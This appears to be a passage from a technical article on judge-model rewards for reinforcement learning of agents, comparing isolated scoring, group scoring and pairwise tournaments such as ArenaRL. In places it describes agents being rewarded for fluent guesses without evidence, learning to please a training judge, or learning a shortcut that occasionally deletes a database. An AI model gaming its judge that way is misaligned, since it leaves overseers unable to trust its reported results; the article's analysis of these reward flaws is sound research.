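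A constant judge score is also useless when it is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* proves this for a system in which one model, the planner, writes out its reasoning and a second model, the executor, uses that reasoning to write a program or solve a problem. Only the planner learns. Let $q$ be the probability that the executor succeeds with the planner's reasoning, $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds without any, and $s$ the judge's score for the reasoning. The expected reward is

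$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,s\,(q-q_0).$$

The second term rewards reasoning that the judge likes, in proportion to how much it helps the executor. Now suppose the judge gives the same score $c$ to everything in the group. The expected reward becomes

$$0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0.$$

For a given problem, $c$ and $q_0$ are the same for every rollout. The reward is therefore just $q$ multiplied by a positive constant, minus another constant, and GRPO removes both when it normalizes these expected rewards. A judge that calls every rollout excellent and a judge that calls every rollout poor lead to the same advantages as having no judge. (In real training, the system estimates success from a few executor runs, so the constant can still affect how much weight each noisy estimate gets.)

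As a remedy, *Correct Is Not Enough* trains a separate model as the judge, using groups that contain one good piece of reasoning and several flawed versions of it. The training pushes the good one's score above the others. Once trained, the judge reads each piece of reasoning alone. A developer with enough examples could therefore teach a judge to make fine distinctions between rollouts of one task and still have it score each rollout separately.

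### Does group scoring separate rollouts usefully?

In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. They use a variant of group scoring to avoid the bunching of scores that occurs when a judge scores each response alone. The model writes four responses to each question, and a judge assesses whether the reasoning attends to the people in the video and follows events in order. The judge reads all four responses together, with instructions to compare them before scoring them from 1 to 10 and to produce a differentiated ranking.

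When the judge scored responses one at a time, more than 73% of the scores fell in the top interval, from 9 to 10. Group scoring spread the scores out, raising the standard deviation within a group from 4.9% to 13.8% of the mean.

A wider spread doesn't necessarily mean the scores are more accurate. The prompt asked the judge to differentiate, and a judge that assigned 1, 4, 7 and 10 at random would produce an even wider spread. Standard GRPO would also remove the extra width, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Group scoring helps GRPO only if it breaks ties correctly or reduces the noise relative to the real differences between rollouts, and the spread alone can't show whether it does either.

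The spread of the judge's scores also matters in this system because Wang, Yang and colleagues add those scores to separate rewards for a correct answer and correct formatting. Scores that vary more have more influence on the total, so switching to group scoring may have acted partly like an increase in the judge's weight. Their basic formula also subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a wider spread leads directly to larger advantages.

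They report that accuracy on their main benchmark was 69.78% with isolated scoring and 71.89% with group scoring. They also report 69.78% for a model trained with only the reward for attending to people, and 71.89% for the full model, trained with both judge rewards. These are probably the same two models, in which case the comparison changes the criteria as well as the scoring method and isn't the controlled comparison that the RULER launch lacked.

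The gain also depends on very few questions. The average gives equal weight to eight categories, and judging from the published figures, the "When" category appears to contain only 14 questions. The full model answered ten of these correctly, two more than the model with one judge reward, and that difference accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.1 points. On a second benchmark, Daily-Omni, the model with one judge reward scored slightly higher than the full model, 62.57% against 61.90%.

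So *AffectOmni* provides good evidence that a group prompt can spread scores out, and very little evidence that the resulting scores are more accurate.

### A group of bad runs still has a winner

Suppose an untrained team attempts the outage task three times without calling a tool, and the judge scores the three guesses 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. GRPO then gives the first guess an advantage of +1.22, the same as it gave the best joke, which scored 0.9.

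This can be useful early in training, when the agent may fail every attempt. The least bad failure may still contain a first step in the right direction, such as a sensible suggestion about where to look. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, all three attempts would tie and the agent would learn nothing from them. But if the top-scoring attempt is better only in some way that doesn't matter, such as a more fluently worded guess, training teaches the agent to word its guesses more fluently.

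GRPO also discards the level of isolated scores, so this problem is not specific to RULER. *Many Voices, One Reward*, for example, scores each response separately with yes/no questions and then puts the scores through the same formula. But a developer with isolated scores can still apply a threshold or track the average before GRPO discards the level.

Group scores can't reliably track progress over time or compare agents scored in different groups, because a 0.9 may mean that a rollout was good or that the others were poor. If a team of agents gets steadily better at diagnosis for a month, the judge may still give about 0.9 to the best rollout in each new group and 0.1 to the worst, since it sees only that group. The average would then stay near 0.5 despite the improvement. For the same reason, an agent that averages 0.6 in its own groups isn't necessarily better than one that averages 0.5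 in different groups. To compare them, the developer would have to put rollouts from both agents in the same groups or use a measure that doesn't depend on the group.

The scores may still contain some information about how well the agent performs overall, because RULER's judge doesn't have to use the whole scale. When every trajectory gets a low score, OpenPipe advises checking that the system prompt defines the task clearly and that the agent is actually attempting it. Uniformly low scores are therefore worth investigating, but one can't average or compare them with confidence.

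### Adding an independent reward

As a partial solution, developers can combine RULER's scores with a reward that assesses each rollout separately. If the developer's code has already assigned a reward to each rollout, RULER saves it under a separate name, and the developer can then add it to RULER's score. The first published version of OpenPipe's documentation didn't include this option, and the current version describes it as usually unnecessary.

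The developer can track the saved reward over time if it measures the same thing in every group. It affects training only if it varies within a group. Suppose the judge favors A's confident wording and scores the three outage rollouts 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. Their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training reinforces A's lucky guess. All three diagnoses are correct, so adding 1 point for a correct diagnosis raises every score equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

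If the developer instead adds 1 point when a tool result supports the diagnosis, the totals become 0.7 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.5 for C. The advantages are now −1.41, +0.83 and +0.58, and training discourages the guess. This works because the independent check detects a difference between the rollouts that the judge missed. In the group of three untrained guesses, no rollout would earn the extra point, so the most fluent guess would still score highest.

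The two rewards also need compatible scales. If the independent reward runs from 0 to 100, the RULER score will make almost no difference unless the independent rewards tie. Even with sensible weights, adding the two may not be the best way to combine them. In the planner system of *Correct Is Not Enough*, training on the executor's success alone gave an average of 52.28% on coding benchmarks. Adding the trained judge's score lowered this to 51.55%, while multiplying that score by the measured benefit to the executor before adding it gave 54.89%. The 0.7-point drop could be chance, but it may also have happened because adding the scores rewards fluent reasoning even when it doesn't help the executor.

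Another approach is to apply the independent check first and compare only the rollouts that pass. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) does this for models that reason about images and text. A verifier checks the answers, and the judge then ranks the rollouts with correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, allowing ties. In the outage, all three rollouts would pass, and the judge would still have to detect that A had no evidence. But if all three diagnoses were wrong, the judge would rank none of them, so no rollout could receive a reward for being the best of a bad group.

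## Pairwise matches and tournaments between rollouts

A group judge has to distinguish all the rollouts in one prompt, which gets harder as the traces grow. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that the complete reasoning of two rollouts can exceed 160,000 tokens. At that length, eight rollouts would need a prompt of about 640,000 tokens. Many designers therefore show the judge two rollouts at a time and use the results to rank the whole group.

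Comparing all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs takes 28 matches for eight rollouts and 120 for sixteen. Running each match in both orders, in case the judge favors whichever rollout comes first, doubles this to 56 and 240. With eight rollouts, the judge then reads each rollout 14 times, whereas it reads each one once in isolated or group scoring.

A knockout needs fewer matches than comparing all pairs. Each match eliminates one rollout, so eight rollouts need only seven matches. But the number of judge calls is a poor predictor of training time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, training took an average of 11.5 hours across several isolated scoring methods, 88.6 hours with all pairs and 59.7 hours with a single knockout, even though the knockout used fewer calls than isolated scoring. Repeating the knockout four times, for 28 calls per task, added only 13 hours.

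### How ArenaRL ranks a group

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ArenaRL, a tournament method meant to replace scoring rollouts one at a time, because those scores bunch together. Its judge reads two rollouts of the same task and scores each from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. For research tasks, three criteria cover the path (the research plan, the use of tools, and how well the searches covered the question) and four cover the answer (relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity). The path and the answer count equally for research tasks, but the path counts for 60% in travel planning.

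The research rubric penalizes redundant tool calls, so rollout C from the outage would lose points for its repeated disk checks. No criterion rewards recovery, so B would get no specific credit for noticing that it had the wrong server's log. The judge may also be unable to fully assess evidence use, because Zhang and colleagues list the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer as its input, but not the tool results. Without them, it could see that A never looked anything up but couldn't check whether B quoted its log correctly.

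ArenaRL has the judge score each pair of rollouts twice, once in each order, and adds each rollout's scores. If the judge gives an extra half point to whichever rollout comes first, each rollout gets that half point once, so the bias cancels.

In an ordinary knockout, the two best rollouts might meet in the first round, and the loser would then rank no higher than the other first-round losers. ArenaRL reduces this risk by seeding the rollouts. The agent generates one rollout, called the anchor, by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, and generates the others with some randomness. Each of the others has one match against the anchor, and the scores determine the seeds. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second seed meets the second from bottom, and so on. For $N$ rollouts, seeding takes $N-1$ matches and the knockout another $N-1$, for a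 total of $2N-2$, or 14 for eight rollouts.

Suppose the outage team makes a fourth attempt, D, by greedy decoding. The solver finds the right log line, but the verifier approves the diagnosis without checking it. With invented scores (each the sum of both orders, so out of 20), the tournament might go as follows:

| Stage | Match | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeding | A against D | 8–15 |
| Seeding | B against D | 17–14 |
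| Seeding | C against D | 16–13 |
| Semifinal | B against A | 17–7 |
| Semifinal | C against D | 15–14 |
| Final | B against C | 16–15 |

D's seeding score is 14, its average over three matches, so the seeds are B, C, D and A. B wins the final and C comes second. D and A lose in the semifinals, so ArenaRL ranks them by accumulated points, which puts D third with 28 and A last with 15.

With four rollouts, the tournament takes six matches, the same number as comparing all pairs. Here C and D meet twice, and A and C never meet. With five or more rollouts, the tournament takes fewer matches, and the difference grows with the number of rollouts.

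ArenaRL then discards the scores and converts each rank into a reward,

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

where the best rollout has rank 0. B, C, D and A get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO's formula turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

### Equal spacing for unequal rollouts

Any four rollouts ranked this way get these same four advantages. B beat C by one point and D beat A by seven, but the advantages in each pair differ by 0.89. C beat D by one point in the semifinal, so training reinforces C and discourages D.

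Equal spacing limits how far GRPO can magnify a tiny lead. The best of eight rollouts can get an advantage of at most +1.53, compared with +2.65 under isolated scoring. But eight equally good rollouts will still get advantages ranging from −1.53 to +1.53, whereas eight equal isolated scores would leave the agent unchanged. Rank rewards therefore solve the problem of noisy near ties only if the judge can reliably pick the better of two similar rollouts. A bracket also hides contradictions, such as B beating C, C beating D, and D beating B.

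The judge may declare a tie, but one rollout must advance from each knockout match. In ArenaRL's published algorithm, the rollout listed second advances when the summed scores are equal. In the opening round, this is always the lower seed. If B and C had tied in the final, C would have won the tournament, and B's advantage would have fallen from +1.34 to +0.45.

Zhou and colleagues keep more of the information from the matches. They count a tie as half a win for each side, estimate Bradley–Terry strengths from the results, and rescale the strengths so that the best rollout gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If B, C and D all tied with one another and beat A, they would each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, while A would get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.73. Training would no longer discourage D for being ranked third when it had tied with B and C.

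### What the tournaments achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, after first fine-tuning it on example rollouts. They tested it on Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel-planning tasks, by having two judge models compare its rollouts with reference rollouts from stronger commercial models. The win rate is the share of comparisons the agent won, leaving out ties. It was 16.4% before reinforcement learning. With groups of eight, five tournament formats raised it as follows:

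| Format | Matches for eight rollouts | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor only: each rollout plays the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss: rollouts with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination: two losses and out, random pairings at first | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of all pairs with half the matches, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for ArenaRL. But with 250 tasks, a win rate near 32% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test can't establish the order of the bottom three rows. The test also measures the trained agent's performance, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately each format ranks rollouts. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba group behind ArenaRL, has released code for all five formats, so other developers can test them on their own tasks.

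The main experiments compare ArenaRL with GRPO and GSPO, a related method that limits updates per whole response instead of per token. GRPO and GSPO both used isolated scores. ArenaRL used groups of 16 rollouts for travel tasks and 8 for Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks.

| Training | Open-Travel win rate | Open-DeepResearch win rate | Open-DeepResearch valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
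| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The research win rates cover only tasks where the agent produced a valid answer, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from about 17 answers. If missing answers count as losses, ArenaRL wins about 64% of the tasks, GRPO about 4%, and the fine-tuned model about 5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing answers mainly to agents running out of context, the amount of text they can handle. It's odd that isolated scoring made this worse, because even a judge that can't make fine distinctions should give a missing answer a low score. The baselines may have had some problem besides bunched scores, in which case the gap overstates the value of comparison.

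ArenaRL's win rate on Open-Travel rose with group size, from 20.8% with groups of two rollouts to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of sixteen. But a larger group also gives the agent more rollouts to learn from at each step, so the improvement may not have come from better rankings.

The model judges' verdicts agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent didn't merely learn to score well with its training judge. This is some reassurance, but the model judges and humans still disagreed on about a quarter of the verdicts, and the overall rate can't show whether the errors favored ArenaRL.

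### Was it the comparison or the trace?

The isolated judges for GRPO and GSPO read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge compared rollouts and also read the path. Either difference could explain the improvement. The final evaluation covered both path and answer, so ArenaRL's agent trained on something close to the test, while the baselines trained on only part of it. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluation judges. The baselines had the same training judge, but they could learn only which answers it scored highly.

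*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, helps to separate these effects. It also tested Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs, with a judge that read only final answers. Pref-GRPO reached 32.2% on Open-Travel, against 16.4% for GRPO with the same base model, judge and answer-only input. On the research tasks, the share of valid answers rose from 17% to 96%.

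So comparison without the trace produced about 16 points of the 25-point gap between GRPO and ArenaRL. The other 10 or so came with adding the trace and switching from all pairs to a seeded tournament. This split is rough because it combines results from two papers.

Comparison still had an unfair advantage in that test. For each group of 16 answers, Pref-GRPO made 120 comparisons, while GRPO made 16 isolated judgments. Each answer was in 15 comparisons, and averaging over them would remove much of the judge's noise even if one comparison were no more accurate than one isolated score.

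Zhang and colleagues also tested the research agents on DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini-2.5-Pro scores only the final report, against a reference report. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. The order is the same as before, even though the path wasn't scored and the evaluation judge wasn't used in training. This is good evidence that the gains weren't just a product of the original evaluation.

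*Reasoning Arena* offers a cleaner comparison because its judge reads the reasoning in both conditions. The agent solves problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics. When all eight attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, checking the answers can't rank them, so Zhou and colleagues send those groups to a judge. Scoring these attempts one at a time led to an average of 51.3% on six benchmarks, and comparing all pairs led to 53.5%. When the judge's scores replaced answer checking for every group, the averages were 47.3% with one-at-a-time scoring and 51.6% with pairwise comparison.

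These gains of 2 to 4 points are much smaller than ArenaRL's, but they don't depend on an evaluation judge's judgment. The isolated judge was still at a disadvantage because it could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, so at least three of any eight attempts had to share a score. Win rates over seven matches allow much finer distinctions. The pairwise judge also made 28 calls per group, compared with 8 for the isolated judge.

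*Tournament-GRPO* also holds the input constant, but it shows the judge only final reports in both conditions. After one pass through the training data, all-pairs comparison scored 46.3 and the best isolated method scored 42.8. After two passes, they were level at 50.6 and 50.7. The isolated method that caught up, GDPO, normalizes the scores on each criterion separately before combining them. Ten tournament settings, each trained only once, averaged 51.8 and ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, so choosing the best setting afterward makes tournaments look more reliable than they were.

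Together, these tests suggest that pairwise rewards often train better agents than scoring each rollout alone, but that when both judges read the same material, the benefit is far smaller than ArenaRL's headline gap. The tests can't show whether comparison made any judge better at noticing recovery, coordination or evidence use, because a win rate doesn't show why the judge preferred one rollout to another.

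### From a ranking to individual steps

In ArenaFlow, the judge picks the winner of each match as in ArenaRL and also names the pivotal steps, meaning the actions that contributed most to the win. Training then reinforces those steps more strongly than the rest of the rollout.

A step named in a later round counts for more, because the rollout has beaten a stronger opponent. For rollout $i$ with advantage $A_i$, step $k$ gets

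$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i,0)\,g_i^k,$$

where $g_i^k$ is 0 for a step that the judge never names and 1 for the rollout's most credited step. The most important step in a good rollout therefore gets twice the usual advantage. Steps in a rollout with a negative advantage get no extra credit, however good they are.

In the outage, B has an advantage of +1.34. If the judge marks B's retrieval of the right log as pivotal in both the semifinal and the final, that step gets +2.68, while the request for the wrong server's log still gets +1.34. ArenaFlow thus still reinforces the mistake, but less than the recovery. An ordinary GRPO update can't weight steps differently within a single rollout.

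The judge also records reusable strategies, called skills, from the matches. ArenaFlow merges the skills from the winning rollout's matches, stores them, and adds up to three relevant ones to the agent's prompt on later tasks. It stops using a skill if, after at least five trials, the skill's average usefulness is negative. Usefulness is based on how often the judge links the skill to pivotal steps.

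Zhang and colleagues report win rates for ArenaFlow of 55.4% on Open-Travel and 69.1% on Open-DeepResearch, against 35.9% and 54.7% for ArenaRL. They trained this version of ArenaRL without the initial fine-tuning, which may be why its scores are lower than the original ones. Much of ArenaFlow's gain came from the skills. Removing the skill memory cut its travel win rate to 41.2%, while removing the extra credit for pivotal steps cut it to 48.6%. The skills add advice to the agent's prompt rather than making the ranking more accurate, so the 55.4% is weak evidence about side-by-side judging itself.

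Using Qwen3-Max for both training and evaluation doesn't seem to explain the result. When GPT-5, which was not an evaluation judge, took its place in training, the travel win rate was 56.8%. The added feedback was also cheap, raising judge calls from 240 to 248 for eight groups of 16 and token use by about 30%. (The 240 calls for ArenaRL amount to one per match, so either this count treats the two orders as a single call or the run didn't swap them.)

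Three human annotators labeled 200 of the comparisons to check the pivotal steps. Their majority vote confirmed about 82% of the steps the judge named, and the judge found about 77% of the steps the majority marked. The annotators' instructions listed correcting a faulty plan and finding decisive evidence as examples of pivotal steps, so the check covers both recovery and evidence use. But the published figures pool all types of step, so a judge that is good at spotting decisive evidence but poor at spotting recovery could still reach them.

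## Tests that give the same judge both tasks

Training results are only indirect evidence of a judge's accuracy. A more direct test is to have one judge assess the same rollouts both alone and side by side, then check its verdicts against a known answer. The cleanest such test is in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), although its rollouts came from a simulated moon lander rather than a language-model agent.

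### Scoring and ranking the same flights

In the simulator, a small neural network learns to fire a lander's engines so that the lander comes to rest on a pad. Yu took 2,046 stretches of flight from five stages of training and described each one in text, including how often the engines fired, snapshots of the lander's motion, and how the flight ended. The descriptions fell into 279 groups of about seven. Flights in a group had the same starting state, and their descriptions covered the flight from the same moment onward.

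Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash each judged descriptions in three ways, with the same statement of the goal each time. They scored single descriptions from 0 to 10, said which of two was better, and ranked whole groups with ties allowed. Yu checked each verdict against the simulator's reward for the rest of the flight and counted a tie as half right.

| Judge | Isolated scores | Group ranking | Direct comparison | Pairs with tied scores |
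| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Group ranking beat isolated scoring by 7.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.5 to 9.0) and by 10.5 points for Flash (8.5 to 12.5). Yu also tested comparing two flights at a time, on a smaller sample of 823 pairs. This was less than a point better than ranking the whole group, so splitting a group into pairs gained little with descriptions this short.

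Yu preregistered the test, writing down the analysis and predictions before collecting the results. One prediction was that a stronger judge would narrow the gap between scoring and ranking, but the gap widened. Flash ranked the flights 1.4 points more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them 1.8 points less accurately. Flash gave a 9 to 731 descriptions and a 0 to another 274, so half of the pairs tied in its scores, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings.

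Ties probably don't explain the whole gap. Since a tie earns half a point, Flash's scores must have been right on about 61% of the pairs they separated. If ranking led only because it broke ties, it would have had to be right on about 71% of the tied pairs, which are presumably harder. It seems more likely that ranking also corrected some pairs that the scores had put in the wrong order.

When two flights were almost equally good, every format was close to chance. Comparison's advantage came from clear differences, where it was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. This fits a simple explanation, in which isolated scores pile up at the ends of the scale and lose differences that the judge can see. It does not support the idea that seeing the candidates together lets a judge make very fine distinctions.

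Some of the judges' apparent errors come from the simulator's scoring, which served as the answer key. When one lander crashed and the other didn't, both judges were almost always right. When one came to rest and the other ran out of time, the judges agreed with the simulator on only 62% to 66% of pairs. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that rule.

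Yu could have given the isolated judge more help. The prompt described only the two ends of the 0 to 10 scale, the judges did minimal reasoning, and Yu used the printed scores. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, probability-weighted averages recovered a preference from most ties, and they might have done so here. The group judge also had short texts to compare, and a few lines about a lander are much easier to keep apart than eight long agent logs.

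### Which judging errors damage training

A judge that is right on two pairs out of three may still be good enough to train an agent, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose each comparison produces a label of +1 if the first rollout is better and −1 if it is worse. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in quality and $q(|\Delta|)$ the probability that the judge gets a pair with that difference wrong. Yu shows that the average label is

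$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde c \mid \Delta] = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\,\bigl(1-2q(|\Delta|)\bigr).$$

If the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs however far apart the two rollouts are, $1-2q$ is 0.5, so the average label is half as strong but each label is just as noisy. If the errors are concentrated among near ties, clear comparisons keep almost their full strength. If the judge tends to choose whichever rollout comes first, that bias adds noise but cancels on average when the order is random.

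To test this, Yu trained landers on the simulator's own comparisons after corrupting about a quarter of them. The final return, the simulator's total reward, was 262 with clean labels, 258 when the errors fell on near ties, and 250 when they favored the first position, but only 70 when they fell on pairs at random. The position result is less secure than the others because, on a second control task, a variant of the method failed in one run out of ten with position errors and in none with clean labels.

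The reassuring result for near ties also assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides, so it doesn't apply to a judge that consistently favors longer reports.

Yu then trained landers on rankings from a real judge, Flash-Lite. The lander now had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the simulator's reward doesn't include. Before training, Flash-Lite picked the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. Yet all five landers trained on its rankings crashed in every episode.

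An untrained lander nearly always crashes, so early in training the judge was comparing one crash with another, which the 98% test hadn't covered. The descriptions also left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near landing from a high-speed impact. Adding these details raised its accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but accuracy on similar crashes stayed near chance, at 53%.

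With the new descriptions, the landers did learn the requirement. Of the flights that didn't crash, 99% ended on the left, compared with 52% for landers trained on the simulator's reward. But only 27% of flights landed, while 30% crashed and 43% ran out of time. Landers trained on perfect comparisons landed 92% of the time.

Yu attributes the remaining gap to near-tied failures. This seems to conflict with the noise test, where errors on near ties did almost no harm, probably because the clear comparisons were still correct and could be enough to train on. The real judge got 22% of the clearly different crashes wrong, close to the rate of random errors that ruined training in the noise test. A developer testing a judge on the outage task should therefore include groups of bad early attempts, such as three guesses made without any tool calls, as well as pairs like A and B.

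Even with a perfect judge, comparisons have another limit because they count wins and ignore their size. Suppose one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The second action wins 90% of comparisons but earns −1.1 on average, and training on comparisons favors it. An agent could similarly learn a shortcut that usually saves a tool call but occasionally deletes a database. GRPO with ordinary scores also chose the action with the lower average in all 20 of Yu's runs on a problem of this kind.

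### Ranking only the correct rollouts

*Prioritizing the Best* tests both kinds of judging on written reasoning about images. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, either scores each rollout from 0 to 1 or ranks the rollouts together. In the ranking version, a program first checks the final answers, and the judge ranks only the rollouts with correct answers.

Suppose $K$ rollouts are correct. If rollout $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its rank score is

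$$s_i = \frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}.$$

A correct rollout's rank score is its win rate against the other correct rollouts, with a tie counting as half a win. The training code subtracts the average rank score, which is always 0.5, and adds 1 for the correct answer. Correct rollouts therefore earn between 0.5 and 1.5, and wrong ones earn 0. If only one rollout is correct, it earns 1.

In the outage, suppose the judge ranks B first, C and D as equals, and A last, while a fifth rollout, E, wrongly blames the network:

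| Rollout | Rank score | Reward | Advantage with ranking | Advantage with the answer check alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | +1.37 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.39 | +0.50 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.39 | +0.50 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.59 | +0.50 |
| E | none | 0 | −1.57 | −2.00 |

Checking only the answer would reinforce A's lucky guess as strongly as B's investigation. With the ranking, training discourages A, though less than it discourages E. C and D get the same advantage, whereas ArenaRL would have to rank one above the other. If the judge considers all the correct rollouts equally good, they all earn 1 and the ranking has no effect.

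*Prioritizing the Best* trains a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tests it on 2,500 questions. Its main measure is reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly with reasoning that agrees with the answer.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Correct answers with consistent reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer check only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
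| Answer check and isolated scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer check and group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Adding either kind of judge made the reasoning much more consistent with the answers. Ranking beat isolated scoring by 2.4 points, but 2.1 of those points came from more correct answers and only 0.3 from fewer cases where a correct answer had contradictory reasoning. The result is therefore little evidence that ranking made the judge better at noticing bad reasoning. Most of the lead came from two of the five benchmarks, and a 2.4-point gap on 2,500 questions is small enough that chance differences between training runs could have affected it.

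Another difference is that only the ranking prompt included the reference answer. A judge given the right answer can more easily find the step where the reasoning goes wrong, and that alone might add a couple of points.

*Prioritizing the Best* also measures how much the rewards change when the judge repeats its work. It calculates the rewards four times for 500 questions with eight rollouts each. The average variance was 0.026 with isolated scores and 0.016 with ranking, as one would expect if a shared prompt removes some of the drift in the judge's standard. However, the ranking method always gives a judge reward of zero to wrong rollouts and to groups with fewer than two correct ones, so those rewards don't vary. If half of the rollouts received these automatic zeros and the average included them, the variance among the rest would be about 0.032, higher than with isolated scores. A fair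 comparison would cover only the rollouts that the judge had to assess under both methods.

### Choosing among real computer-use runs

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) used real traces from an agent that operates a desktop computer through mouse clicks, typing and code. They ran the agent ten times on each of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and had a judge choose one run per task. They then used the benchmark's own scripts to check whether the chosen run had succeeded.

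Their method, Behavior Judge, gives the judge summaries of what each action changed instead of the full trace. A model writes these summaries by comparing the screen before and after each action. This model also gets a marker showing where the agent clicked and an enlarged view of that area, because agents sometimes miss a button and continue as if they had pressed it. The judge then reads the summaries for all ten runs, along with each run's first and last screenshots, and picks the best run in a single call.

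For the isolated condition, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, which scored each run from 1 to 5. They chose the run with the highest score and broke ties at random. The runs came from an agent based on GPT-5 Mini, which succeeded on 49.8% of tasks in a single attempt. Choosing runs by WebJudge's scores raised the success rate to only 50.4%, while choosing them with Behavior Judge raised it to 60.2%.

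That is a gap of about 35 tasks, but the summaries account for part of it. When the comparative judge was given plain screenshots instead, the success rate was 56.0%. This was still better than WebJudge, even though a limit of 50 screenshots left the comparative judge with only five from each of the ten runs. About 4 of the 10 points therefore came from the summaries, and the other 5.6 came from comparison and any other differences between the two judges.

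The two methods differed in several other ways. A five-point scale guarantees ties among ten runs. Behavior Judge's prompt has a long list of guidelines suited to OSWorld, such as preserving a spreadsheet's formatting and closing Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. WebJudge had its own prompt, adapted for desktop tasks. The comparative judge was GPT-5, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't say which model ran WebJudge. The experiment lacked a control judge that scored the same summaries one run at a time, with the same model and guidelines.

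They also compared two side-by-side methods: showing the judge all the runs at once, and showing it two at a time, with each winner compared against the next run. With two to five runs per task, showing all the runs at once did better every time, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Short summaries probably helped, since the judge didn't have to keep five full traces apart.

A human check suggests that the judge was more accurate than the scripts indicated. With GPT-5 as the agent, 159 tasks had both successful and failed runs, so the judge's choice could change the result. The judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of those tasks, compared with about 62% for random choice, estimated from the overall success rates. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the 35 apparent mistakes by hand and decided that most of the chosen runs had completed the task in a way the script didn't recognize. This raised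 the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they rechecked only the apparent mistakes, so the inspection could raise the figure but not lower it, and they didn't check WebJudge's choices this way.

In 8 of the 12 confirmed mistakes, the summary was wrong. In one, the summarizing model missed a minus sign and reported a color setting of −17 as 17. In the other 4 mistakes, the part of the agent that writes code had finished the job, but the part that controls the screen didn't notice and redid or overwrote the work. The extra work made the summary longer and more detailed, and the judge preferred that run to one that had finished in one step. Seeing the runs together didn't prevent these mistakes, and the summaries may have made the coordination failure harder to spot.

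*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) also found that comparison did better on real runs, but by a smaller margin. The team's agent answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. The agent got 59.4% of them right when the judge scored each complete attempt separately and 63.0% when the judge selected from a list, a difference of six questions. The team also used the judge during the run to choose between possible next steps, and selecting from a list did better there with three search methods, by four to eight questions each. Because these results all favor the list, they are some evidence of a real effect, but each gap is small enough to be chance.

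### When isolated scoring gets more help

In many of these tests, the isolated judge has a coarser scale, less information or fewer readings. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference in scale by using the same model and the same scale from 1 to 10 in both conditions. In the pairwise condition, the judge scores two solutions in one prompt. On 300 real software bugs with eight proposed fixes each, isolated scoring chose a working fix for 28.3% of bugs and pairwise scoring for 33.3%. Always taking the first fix would have solved 26.3%. An agent wrote the fixes, but the judge saw only the changes to the code, not the steps the agent took.

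Singh and colleagues give examples from programming contests of how scoring solutions in isolation can go wrong. On one problem, the isolated judge gave 12 of 16 solutions a 10 out of 10 and selected one that was too slow for large inputs. The pairwise judge selected a faster, correct solution. On another problem, the isolated judge gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10, so breaking ties wouldn't have helped.

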